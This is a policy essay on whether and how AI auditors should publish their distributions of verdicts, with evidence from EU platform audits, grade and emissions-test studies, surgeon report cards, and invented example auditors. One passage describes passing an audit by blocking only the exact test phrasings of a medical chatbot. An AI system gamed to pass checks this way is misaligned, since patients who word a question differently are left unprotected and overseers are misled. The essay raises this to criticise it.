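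Platforms also rarely switched auditors. Of the 19 audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress did. AliExpress used KPMG in the first round, and Zornetta cites an FTI audit of AliExpress from December 2025. If that was its second-round audit, FTI lost X as a client after a harsh report and gained AliExpress, which was also under investigation.

FTI wasn't strict about everything. It found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission's preliminary charges accused X of breaching it. This was one of the few chances to compare an auditor's verdict with a regulator's view of the same duty. Such comparisons are a natural back-check, a second assessment that tests the first. The other firms withhold opinions wherever the Commission is investigating, so outsiders can't make these comparisons for their audits.

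### Wikipedia's reversal

Wikipedia went from the best record in the first round of audits to the worst in the second. Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York City, did both audits. It found Wikipedia compliant with all 77 applicable duties in the first, but a year later Wikipedia had the highest share of negative verdicts of any platform, 23% in KPMG's chart.

KPMG doesn't explain the reversal, but part of it comes from how KPMG counted verdicts. Wikipedia's second report gave one verdict for each article of the law, while most reports gave one for each duty within an article. KPMG copied each of Wikipedia's verdicts to every duty under the article, so one negative verdict on an article with seven duties would have counted as seven.

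This can't explain why Wikipedia had any negatives at all. Its compliance may have got worse, but it is at least as likely that the first audit was too generous. Zornetta points out that the first audit found Wikipedia compliant with a rule on using standard templates for transparency reports before the law establishing those templates had come into force. The first audit also didn't follow ISAE 3000, the usual international standard for audits of non-financial information, although most of the other reports did. If the auditor was more careful in the second year, Wikipedia's figures could have got worse even if its compliance hadn't changed.

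### Different tests for the same duty

The Commission provided templates for the reports, which make results easier to compare across audits, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website. The templates standardise the layout and the verdicts, but not the tests used to reach them. Zornetta notes that the Commission deliberately set no standard definitions or benchmarks. Even the big audit firms had warned that the lack of these would make platforms harder to compare.

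The platforms often supplied the standard they were audited against. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report left the definition of ambiguous terms to Meta. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly mild, but found no case in which EY called any of Facebook's definitions inadequate. A positive verdict may therefore mean only that the platform met its own standard.

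Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight social media platforms checked one duty, letting influencers label paid posts. All eight platforms passed, four of them with comments. The only step all eight audits shared was asking managers or other responsible staff how the process worked. Seven platforms had a labelling tool, and their auditors all opened it, but only five checked whether other users could see the label. Deloitte sampled a single video for LinkedIn. X passed even though it had no labelling tool and expected users to add hashtags such as #ad.

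The checks varied even among EY's five audits. EY told Facebook to keep a list of all the places where labels should appear, but didn't ask this of other platforms that seemed just as complex. Its Pinterest report didn't mention Pinterest's main labelling tool for influencers. Every auditor would have a 100% pass rate on this duty, although some did much more checking than others.

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, looking at rules on recommender systems, adverts aimed at children, and adverts that use sensitive personal data. One rule bans adverts based on profiling if the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a child. EY passed Meta's platforms on this rule, accepting the age that users had given as reasonable certainty. EY also passed YouTube and said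 it had validated the platform's system for telling children from adults, but reported no method or error rate.

KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it couldn't determine whether changing the settings had properly altered users' recommendations throughout the year because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. The sample was small, and the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports. But if the pattern is general, a low share of negative conclusions may partly reflect an auditor's willingness to claim more than it tested.

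The gap between what auditors judged and what they tested was widest for algorithms. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements elsewhere. The firms still gave verdicts on the duties that concern recommender systems. They could check that a setting existed and that the published description matched the code, but they could learn little from this about what the system recommends to people. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the system shows them.

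### Better platforms or softer grading?

Like the US deficiency rates, negative verdicts could have fallen because the work improved or because judgement became more lenient. Changes in what KPMG counted seem to explain little of the fall.

KPMG's percentages leave out disclaimers, in which the auditor withholds an opinion, so a negative opinion that became a disclaimer would not be counted. X's nine first-round negatives are the clearest example, but removing them lowers the first-round share of negative opinions only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Disclaimers also became less common overall. KPMG's chart implies that auditors reached no conclusion on about 4% of duties per platform in the second round, compared with about 8% in Zornetta's figures for the first.

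Four platforms were new in the second round, including Stripchat, an adult video site that received only positives. Leaving Stripchat out would lower the second-round share of positives by about one percentage point. Most of the change therefore happened at platforms that kept the same auditor.

There are good reasons to think much of the improvement was real. In the first round, the main causes of negatives were missing controls, poor records and immature processes, which a company can fix in a year. Platforms also had to respond to each recommendation, and many agreed to act. YouTube, for example, promised to let people label paid videos in its mobile app. Negatives also rose on trusted flaggers and on replies to people who report content, which would be unlikely if auditors had become more lenient on every topic.

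More lenient grading may be part of the reason some negative verdicts became positive with comments. On recommender systems, negative verdicts fell from 13–25%, depending on the duty, to zero. Over the same period, 18–30% of verdicts on these duties were positive with comments. KPMG writes that many platforms still don't explain well enough how their systems weigh different factors. One auditor might call that a breach and another a suggested improvement, and the published totals don't show whether auditors changed their threshold for a negative verdict.

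Even a real improvement may not have made the platforms much safer. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments, and seldom checked whether the conclusions were right. Platforms could therefore do better on such an audit by keeping better records.

The Commission's own investigations could provide an independent test, but they are slow. By January 2026, it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. These had led to five sets of preliminary findings, two binding commitments and one fine, of €120 million, against X.

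The third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets AI assistants search the reports and cite the relevant pages. This should make it much quicker to compile each auditor's distribution of verdicts. For the first round, that meant combining two studies that used different labels. KPMG published its figures for the second round about two months after the reports came out, so figures for the third may appear in early 2027.

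## Would published rates lead clients to lenient auditors, or auditors to adjust their verdicts?

A developer could use a table of pass rates to find a lenient auditor as easily as an insurer could use it to avoid one. When Cornell University put its courses' median grades online, students moved towards the courses with higher grades. Whether AI developers would do the same depends mainly on whether a pass from a strict auditor is worth more to them, and often it won't be. Auditors might also improve their figures without changing their standards, for example by turning away difficult clients. Some heart surgeons seem to have turned away very sick patients after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates.

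### Median grades at Cornell

In 1996 Cornell's Senate voted to publish courses' median grades online and print them on students' transcripts. The reasoning was similar to the case for publishing auditors' verdicts. A B- in a course with a median of C+ can be a better result than a B+ in a course with a median of A, and anyone reading the transcript could now see that. The Senate hoped students would then be more willing to take strictly graded courses.

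Cornell put the medians online in late 1997, but technical problems delayed the plan to add them to transcripts. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (2007) reported that students entering in 2008 would be the first to have medians on their transcripts. Until then, students could easily look up which courses had high medians, while an employer reading a transcript saw only the student's own grades.

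Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, examined more than 800,000 Cornell grades from 1990 to 2004. Before Cornell put courses' median grades online, a course's past median had no detectable effect on its enrolment. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18% higher enrolment. Students apparently used the website to choose courses, since it averaged 103 visits a day while they were registering for the next semester and 48 a day when there was no registration.

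The 18% comes from the courses where students had the most freedom to choose. When Bar and Zussman added courses taught every semester, many of them compulsory, the effect was no longer significant. They also couldn't rule out that students took a high median as a sign of good teaching.

The effect on grades was much smaller than on enrolment. Cornell's average grade rose from 3.10 in 1990 to about 3.30 in 2004, on a scale up to 4.3. Bar and Zussman's simulation suggests the move to lenient courses added about 0.02 points. Better students, judging by their admission test scores, explained another 0.03 points between 2000 and 2004 alone.

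Grades did become a worse guide to which students were best. Bar and Zussman ranked economics graduates by their ordinary grades and again after adjusting for the average grade in each course. By their measure, the two rankings differed more than three times as much for students who could see the medians throughout their degree as for those who never could. An employer comparing two graduates by their grades would have been misled more often, even though the average grade had hardly changed.

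Cornell eventually dropped the policy. Senzon (2024) reports in *University Says Goodbye to Grade Medians* that the faculty took the medians off the website in 2011, after which students shared them on Reddit, and that it voted in December 2023 to remove them from transcripts as well. The resolution cited research on grade inflation at Cornell, which Senzon says found that enrolment in courses with A-range medians had grown by over 42%, while the share of such courses had grown by only about 16%.

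But that research compared the years before 1998 with 1998 to 2004, when transcripts still didn't show the medians. It therefore tested what happens when the people choosing a grader get the figures and the people relying on the grades mostly don't. Bar and Zussman thought putting the medians on transcripts might reduce the effect or even reverse it. But *Putting grades in context*, a later paper by Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, uses a model to show that informing transcript readers can still raise the average grade and make some transcripts less informative.

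### Emissions tests in California and New York

In most of California, a car must pass an emissions test every two years. Private garages carry out the tests, and drivers have little interest in an accurate result, because failing costs them money while the health benefits go mostly to other people.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied how drivers chose among 29 neighbouring car-testing firms in Fresno. Drivers whose cars passed in 1990 had an estimated 70% chance of returning to the same firm in 1992, compared with 54% for drivers whose cars failed. Drivers also preferred firms that failed fewer cars overall. Hubbard estimates that, all else being equal, an independent garage would get half as much business with a failure rate of 24% as with a rate of 16%.

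Regulators had prevented anyone from publishing these failure rates, so drivers presumably relied on word of mouth. Part of the effect may have come from things Hubbard couldn't measure, such as free retests at firms that also happened to fail fewer cars. The pattern didn't hold for service stations, where drivers seemed to prefer those with higher failure rates. But the garages evidently knew what their customers wanted. Hubbard had earlier found that leniency by private inspectors cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%.

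Competition seems to make this worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites in New York State, where the law fixes the price of a test, so garages have to compete in other ways. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Pass rates didn't rise in the same way at sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.

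New firms were the most likely to respond to competition by being lenient. They had few regular customers and couldn't attract any by cutting prices. AI auditing will probably have many new firms over the next few years, and their first published pass rates will be among the few things a client can learn about them.

Cornell's students hardly responded to grading differences until the university published them, while Fresno's drivers found the lenient garages without published figures. The largest AI developers are probably more like the drivers, because they can ask an auditor about its criteria and hire people who have worked with several firms. A published table would give them little new information and would mostly inform relying parties. A start-up buying its first audit is more like a student, and the table could make it much easier for the start-up to find a lenient auditor.

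### When a strict pass is worth buying

Assume that a developer wants the auditor that gives it the highest expected benefit, and ignore differences in fees for now. It will pick the strict auditor only if:

chance of passing with the strict auditor × value of a strict pass > chance of passing with the lenient auditor × value of a lenient pass

The strict and lenient auditors compared earlier passed 66% and 86.6% of their clients, who were equally risky. A developer with average chances of passing would choose the strict auditor only if its pass were worth more than about 1.31 times (0.866 / 0.66) as much as the lenient auditor's.

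An insurer might pay that premium. Suppose each unsafe system costs its insurer $1 million on average. About 4.5% of the systems the strict auditor passed were unsafe, against 20.8% for the lenient one, so the insurer's expected losses per system are roughly $45,000 and $208,000. It could offer the strict auditor's client a discount of up to $163,000. If a lenient pass is worth $500,000 to the developer, the discount makes a strict pass worth 1.33 times as much, which is just enough to justify choosing the strict auditor. If a lenient pass is worth $1 million because it opens up a large market, the ratio is only 1.16, and the developer should go to the lenient auditor. An insurer that isn't sure the strict auditor is stricter will offer a smaller discount.

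The required premium grows if failing itself harms the developer. If a fail does damage worth half as much as a lenient pass, through delay or lost customers, a strict pass must be worth about 1.47 times as much as a lenient one. The premium shrinks if the developer can fix the problems and try again. A developer that expects to pass eventually with either auditor only has to weigh the premium against the extra repairs and the wait.

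Large customers have similar reasons to pay more. A hospital that could be sued over a chatbot's advice should prefer a chatbot that a strict auditor has passed. Regulators have even more influence, because they could refuse to recognise a lenient auditor's verdicts, which would make those verdicts nearly worthless.

In many other cases the client needs only a certificate. Using a strict garage doesn't help a driver register a car any faster. An employer in New York City complies with the hiring law by posting an audit from any independent auditor, and a company filling in a procurement form may only have to tick a box to confirm that it was audited. A developer in this position gains nothing by choosing a strict auditor, because a pass from a lenient one is worth just as much. X may have had no reason to value a strict verdict when it replaced the auditor that had criticised its handling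 of systemic risks.

Evidence from accounting is mixed. Swedish lenders charged more to the clients of lenient audit partners, but US audit offices that gave many adverse opinions grew more slowly.

### Developers who know their own systems

Developers usually know something about how safe their systems are, which affects their choice of auditor. The strict auditor passes 90% of safe systems and the lenient one 98%, so a developer confident that its system is safe would choose the strict auditor if a pass from that auditor were worth about 9% more. The strict auditor passes 10% of unsafe systems and the lenient one 60%, so a developer who knows its system is unsafe would choose the strict auditor only if a pass from that auditor were worth six times as much.

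If the premium were anywhere between those two figures, careful developers would choose the strict auditor and careless ones the lenient auditor. Something similar happened at Cornell, where the best students were less drawn to lenient courses. Students with high admission test scores made up 35% of a course on average, and their share was 4.5 percentage points lower when the course's median was one grade higher.

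This sorting would help relying parties who already knew which auditor was strict and which was lenient, because a client's choice of auditor would itself be a sign of quality. But it could make the published table misleading. If the sorting were complete, the strict auditor would see only safe systems and pass 90% of them, while the lenient one would see only unsafe systems and pass 60%. An insurer going by the pass rates would give its discount to the lenient auditor's clients, even though every system that auditor passed was unsafe.

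Real developers are less certain about their systems, so the sorting would be less extreme, but moderate sorting would still bring the two pass rates together. The published figures might therefore reveal less about which auditor is stricter as the rule does more to reward strictness.

### Strict auditors might relax

Auditors would also see each other's figures. At Occidental College, administrators began telling instructors the average grades across campus each semester. Lehr (2016), in *Information and Inflation*, found that grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses with below-average grades than in courses with above-average grades. Instructors in the stricter courses gave more As and fewer Bs and Cs, although the sciences didn't follow this pattern.

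Those instructors may have thought it unfair to give their students lower grades than everyone else. A strict auditor that passes 70% of clients also has a commercial reason to relax its standards if the table shows that its competitors pass 90%. Before publication, it might have assumed that its competitors were equally strict.

How far an auditor relaxes its standards may depend on how badly it needs clients. *Equilibrium Grading Policies With Implications for Female Interest in STEM Courses* (Ahn, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2024) found that strict grading reduces enrolment in science and technology courses, and that professors' grading depends partly on how many students want their courses. Differences in demand explained much of why science courses gave lower grades. An AI auditor with a long waiting list could likewise stay strict and still have enough clients. Demand for auditors grew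 faster than the profession in 2026, which should protect strict firms for now, but new entrants could end that protection within a few years.

Harvard's faculty took a different approach in May 2026 and voted to limit A grades to 20%. *Harvard faculty vote to cap 'A' grades at 20%* (Kornick, 2026) quotes a faculty statement that called grade inflation a collective-action problem that "no one faculty member could fix." AI auditors have the same problem, but capping their passes would make little sense, because an auditor would have to fail some systems even in a year when every system it examined was safe.

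### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. In 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing rates for both hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of trouble that no database records, so they could easily improve their figures by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

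*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether publishing death rates for heart surgery led hospitals to choose healthier patients. It used the records of elderly Americans treated between 1987 and 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which published the rates, with changes in other states. It also looked separately at everyone who had gone to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so this group shows whether patients in general were getting healthier.

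The average illness of bypass patients, measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before, fell by roughly 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. Surgeons in the two states did more bypass operations, but all the increase was among healthier patients.

Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks became more common. Their death rate rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

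Dranove and colleagues cite earlier studies that found dramatic improvements in New York's bypass surgery, along with evidence that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients. They object that these studies looked only at people who had the operation. If surgeons stop operating on the patients most likely to die, the death rate among surgical patients falls even if surgeons operate no better.

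This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that surgery failed to improve. A 2012 paper by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better care when states published report cards, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012). Dranove and colleagues' data end in 1994, soon after publication began, so the study may have missed slower improvements. When the researchers used only three nearby states for comparison, the increase in hospital spending was no longer significant, though the harm to sicker patients remained.

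The study also found one clear benefit. Teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care, began to treat a larger share of the most severely ill heart attack patients. The most difficult AI systems might likewise go to the audit firms best able to test them. Or good auditors might avoid those systems, leaving their developers with whichever firm worried least about its reputation.

An AI auditor might want either a high or a low pass rate, unlike surgeons, who all want a low death rate. A high pass rate attracts clients who need only a certificate, while a low one may impress insurers. Some auditors might therefore avoid difficult clients while others seek them out, and neither choice would be good evidence of how strictly they judge.

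### Ways to change the figures

In 2026, Pellworth, the fictional chatbot auditor, passed 85% of its 60 clients, failed 5%, and rated 8% of its 500 findings high or critical. The table below shows how it could have changed those figures while applying the same standard to every system.

| What Pellworth does | Effect on its figures | A good reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns away five difficult clients, of which it would have failed three and conditionally passed two | Pass rate rises from 85% to 93%; no fails | It lacks the expertise to test them |
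| Adds ten tiny clients and fails six of them | Fail rate rises from 5% to 13% | Small developers need audits too |
| Relabels 20 of its passes "pass with observations" | Plain passes fall from 85% to 52% | Readers learn more from a finer scale |
| Splits each of 100 minor findings into three | Serious findings fall from 8% to 6% of the total | The flaws have different causes |
| Splits each serious finding into two | Serious findings rise from 8% to 15% of the total | The flaws have different causes |
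| Lets nine troubled clients fix their problems before it records a verdict | Pass rate rises from 85% to 100% | Patients get safer chatbots |

Stockbrokers had similar methods, such as new rating scales and weekend downgrades. Auditors would have more options than brokers did, because they would also decide what counts as a finding and when an audit is complete.

Failing small clients may be the cheapest way for an auditor to look strict. If each of the ten new clients pays $5,000 and the largest client pays $500,000, losing all ten would cost Pellworth a tenth of what losing the largest would. Bennett and colleagues found a related pattern in New York, where competition had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Garages were lenient mainly towards customers they might lose. An auditor's overall fail rate could likewise hide lenient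 treatment of the clients it most wants to keep.

Most of these changes would be hard to prove from outside. Pellworth could defend every one with the reason in the last column, and it might be telling the truth. Even its own staff might disagree about whether they had turned a client away because the system was too technical or because it was likely to fail.

### Fixing the fault first

Audits often do good by letting clients fix faults before the verdict. If Pellworth's testers find that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the developer corrects it the next week, patients are safer than if Pellworth had failed the chatbot and the developer had taken it to another auditor. A rule that encouraged auditors to record fails as early as possible, just to have some in their published table, would make this cooperation harder.

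The same can be true of turning clients away. A surgeon should decline to operate if surgery would do the patient more harm than good, and perhaps surgeons in New York had been operating on too many very sick people. Dranove and colleagues considered this possibility but found that sicker patients did worse after the change, so over-operating is unlikely to be the main explanation.

A repair should be judged by whether it removed the fault. The emissions tests that Bennett and colleagues studied read fault codes stored in the car's computer. A mechanic can fix the engine, or erase the codes and test the car before the computer has had time to detect the fault again. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, found that half of the failing cars they reset could pass this way under the rules for older models.

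Pellworth's client has a similar choice. It could retrain the chatbot to refuse any dosing question it can't answer reliably, or block the six phrasings that Pellworth's testers used. The chatbot would pass either way if Pellworth repeated its original questions, but only retraining would protect a patient who worded the question differently.

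## What would a disclosure rule need to contain to work?

A workable rule would require auditors to report every engagement they begin, including those that end without a verdict, and would have someone else compile the figures. It would also require independent checks of a sample of verdicts for accuracy. In India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly when an experiment combined such checks with changes to who chose and paid them.

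### What counts as one verdict

The rule could require auditors to count engagements (each one client's audit from start to finish), requirements or findings. Engagements are the easiest for a buyer to understand and the hardest for an auditor to manipulate, but there are few of them.

Requirements give more data, as in the EU's platform audits, but the totals are comparable only if auditors work from the same list.

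The rule has to cover findings, because red-team exercises often produce nothing else. But an auditor can raise the number of findings by splitting one flaw into three. One remedy is to publish the share of engagements with at least one serious finding, which splitting doesn't change.

Engagements are the best main unit to count because every auditor has them. For audits against a shared standard, auditors could also report their verdicts on each requirement, with findings in a separate table.

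### A common severity scale

Shares of "high" findings mean little if each auditor defines "high" for itself. A common scale could define it by the harm and by how easily testers caused it. For example, a flaw might be "high" if it could seriously injure someone and appeared in at least one in 100 ordinary attempts. Pellworth's medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in six of 400 attempts, or 1.5%. That flaw would qualify if the oddly phrased questions count as ordinary. The lead auditor would still have to decide whether they do, but she would have less room to be lenient.

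A single scale will fit some products badly. The rule could instead let auditors keep their own scales and require them all to grade the same 30 written findings each year. This would show which firms grade gently without revealing anything about a client. Medical laboratories do something similar when they analyse identical samples. But auditors would know they were being tested, and might be stricter with an imaginary client than with one whose contract is up for renewal.

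### Engagements that disappear

An auditor that reports only passes and fails can keep bad results out of its figures by letting clients quit before a verdict. The published total should therefore include audits that were abandoned and those where the auditor reached no conclusion.

The rule would have to say when an engagement begins. Counting from the signing of the contract would include projects that ended for reasons unrelated to the audit, such as a merger. Counting from the first test would let a client withdraw uncounted during planning, when it may already be able to guess the verdict. The signing date is safer if auditors also give a reason for each abandoned engagement. Clients could still pay for a private "readiness assessment" and order the audit only if the assessment went well, so any such assessment by the same firm should count as the start, although this would not cover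 assessments by other firms.

An auditor may also lower a finding's severity or withdraw it after hearing from the client, and sometimes it should. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Readers could tell corrections from undue influence if the table gave each finding's severity before and after the client's comments, along with the reason for any change. Auditors might respond by discussing findings with the client before writing them down. Requiring testers to log each finding on the day they make it would make this harder, though they could still call the client first.

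### Splits, dates and who does the counting

Separate figures for each type of system would account for some of the differences in case mix. Separate figures for repeat clients would show whether an auditor is more lenient with those it hopes to keep. A column for clients that buy other services would serve the same purpose as the row on banking clients in a stockbroker's table. Desai gives the example of an evaluator reviewing controls it helped design. The table should show one split at a time, because splitting 40 engagements by all three at once would leave many groups with only one or two clients.

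The table is meant to describe the auditor, whose habits probably change more slowly than AI products do, so it can include verdicts that are too old to tell readers much about current products. Quarterly figures would be mostly noise. A yearly table covering the past two or three years, with the latest year shown separately, is a reasonable compromise for all but the largest firms.

It would be better for auditors to send one record per engagement to a public registry, such as the one California is setting up, than to compile their own tables, as brokers do. Self-compiled tables are cheap, but each auditor would interpret the categories in its own favour, whereas a registry would apply the same rules to everyone. The registry would need staff to check the records and legal protection for the clients' names. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and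 independent assessments of auditors paid for by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. Either could take on the work, but an assessor paid by AI companies would need protection from their influence.

### A specimen disclosure

Corriden, an invented auditor, completed or abandoned 40 engagements in 2027 and 2028.

| Outcome | New clients, audits only | Repeat clients, audits only | Clients that also buy other services | All |
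|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first test | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Passed after repairs | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Failed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No conclusion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Abandoned | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** | **14** | **10** | **40** |

It recorded 300 findings in those engagements.

| Severity | Before the client's comments | In the final record |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12 | 5 |
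| High | 48 | 31 |
| Medium | 110 | 128 |
| Low | 130 | 124 |
| Withdrawn | – | 12 |
| Engagements with a critical or high finding | 22 | 15 |

Three notes accompany the tables:

- Six of the eight abandoned engagements ended after Corriden had recorded a critical or high finding.
- Of the 24 serious findings that Corriden lowered or withdrew, seven changed because the client supplied new evidence, three because the testers had made a mistake, and 14 because the client disagreed about the severity.
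- Corriden passed 17 of 22 chatbots and nine of 18 agents (systems that can act in other software).

A hospital manager who is about to buy a chatbot that Corriden passed might check the auditor's record. Corriden could truthfully state on its website that 93% of its verdicts were passes, since it passed 26 clients and failed two. But only 65% of its engagements ended in a pass, and only 38% of the systems passed at the first test. If the six clients that left after a serious finding had stayed and failed, Corriden's fail rate would be 24% instead of 7%.

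The manager would then look at the severity changes. Clients that bought other services had 18 of the 60 serious findings, and Corriden lowered the severity of 12 of them. It did the same for 12 of the 42 findings from everyone else. If the findings were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They aren't fully independent, and clients that work closely with Corriden may be better at finding evidence. But 14 of the changes involved no new evidence, and the manager would want to know which clients those were.

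Corriden's fail rate is weak evidence because, with only two fails in 28 verdicts, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. The tables are more useful for suggesting questions the hospital can ask the chatbot's developer. It can ask whether the system passed its first test, whether the developer buys anything else from Corriden, and whether Corriden downgraded any serious finding and, if so, whether the hospital may see it. A developer with good answers has little reason to refuse to give them.

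### When there are only a few possible clients

Corriden has enough clients that publishing its distribution of verdicts doesn't reveal any one client's result, but an auditor of frontier AI developers may have only two. If that auditor publishes one pass and one fail, the client that passed knows that the other failed. Everyone else can work this out too once the passing client announces its certificate.

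Statistical agencies often deal with this by suppressing small numbers. The US Medicare agency, for instance, doesn't release counts from one to ten. Under that rule, Corriden's table would omit the counts of fails, abandoned engagements and missing conclusions, which are the figures a sceptical buyer most wants. A reader could still subtract the 26 passes from the total of 40 to learn that 14 clients had not passed, but wouldn't know why.

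Pooling several years of verdicts gives a larger total, but often from the same clients. After five years, an auditor with two frontier clients would have ten verdicts, and each client could subtract its own from the totals to get the other's. Overlapping reporting periods can also reveal results for a single year. If an auditor reports two fails for 2026–2028 and three for 2027–2029, at least one client failed in 2029.

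| Approach | What the public would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress small numbers | Mostly the number of passes | Hides the unfavourable results |
| Pool several years | Long-run rates | Few clients, however many verdicts; slow to show a change |
| Report confidentially to a regulator | Only what the regulator releases | Relying parties depend on the regulator to act |

Confidential reporting is the best of the three for a small market, because the regulator can see every verdict and investigate odd patterns. But the PCAOB's unpublished criticisms show how long outsiders may wait to learn of a problem.

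It may be simpler to publish each frontier developer's verdict under its own name, as Illinois will broadly do from 2028. A table would then reveal nothing new, and the public has a strong interest in knowing whether one of these few companies failed. However, developers might stop commissioning voluntary audits. A sensible rule would require named verdicts for audits the law requires, a public table from auditors with at least ten different clients, and confidential reports from the rest. New firms would often have fewer than ten clients, and evidence from New York's garages suggests that new firms are the most tempted to be lenient. The registry should at least publish their names and how many engagements they have begun.

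This problem will extend beyond frontier developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut that may approve at most five independent verification organisations. If each starts with a few clients, none would have a publishable table for some time.

### Contracts, security and free speech

Confidentiality agreements are a manageable obstacle. Many already allow disclosures that the law requires, and a statute could override those that don't. Starting with contracts signed after the rule takes effect would be fairer but slower. Under a voluntary scheme, auditors would have to add a clause that lets them include the engagement in their published figures, and they could treat a client's refusal as a warning sign.

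Totals also reveal little that would help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. In its summary, the UK AI Security Institute describes an exception for sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. The number of critical findings across 40 clients is far less sensitive. If the total covers only two clients, though, attackers could use a single critical finding to work out where to look before the developer has fixed the problem.

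Publishing such findings after a delay would help, but the AI field has no settled custom for how long to wait. Carlini, a researcher who used to test conventional software for security flaws, said in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that conventional testing has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, while disclosure of AI flaws is ad hoc.

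In the US, an auditor could also challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, the government has more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts have disagreed about how far the decision applies beyond advertising.

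The number of times an auditor has failed a client is about as factual as a disclosure can be, even though each verdict was an opinion. Requiring auditors to explain those opinions would be easier to challenge in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled them to take positions on controversial subjects. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring only counts, in the auditor's own categories if necessary, and leaving any comparison to the registry. Requiring auditors to adopt the state's severity scale, or to print a warning that their pass rate is unusually high, would be harder to defend.

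### Are the methods too immature?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group for software companies, argued against early standardisation in an August letter opposing SB 813. It said that audit methods vary with the type of system, the risk, the setting and the purpose of the audit, so a state scheme could favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best. The alliance wanted lawmakers to decide first which uses of AI need outside verification, and then build on international standards. It recommended risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, as more established tools.

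The letter was about designating auditors, but its argument also applies to a table of verdicts. If one auditor spends a week trying to break a system and another spends a day reading its documentation, comparing their pass rates would be meaningless and might reward the less thorough auditor.

The software industry isn't united on this. OpenAI belongs to the alliance but supported both of California's auditing laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). EY, which sells audits, is also a member.

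In its letter, the Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 doesn't require auditors to show a record of comparable work or to have their methods independently validated. A record of verdicts would supply part of what the group found missing. Buyers now rarely get even a description of an evaluator's experience. Staufer and colleagues found that only three of 20 evaluation reports gave the evaluators' background, a category that includes their track record.

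Counting verdicts also doesn't require auditors to use the same method. The EU published graded audits of platforms without setting common tests, and the results still showed a gap between EY and its competitors that deserves an explanation. Sharp disagreement between two auditors working to the same standard is useful evidence of how immature the methods are.

The alliance is right about comparisons, though, because ranking auditors across different standards in 2027 would be a mistake. A cautious rule would start with the counts of abandoned engagements and lowered findings, which need little agreement about methods. It would compare pass rates only among audits against the same standard. It should also have a review date, because an industry can always say its methods are still developing. CDT warns of the opposite danger, that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies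 more than it protects people.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Even a registry with well-defined categories would record only what auditors chose to conclude. The experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how to check whether those conclusions are true.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), less than taking and analysing the samples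 would usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing the readings.

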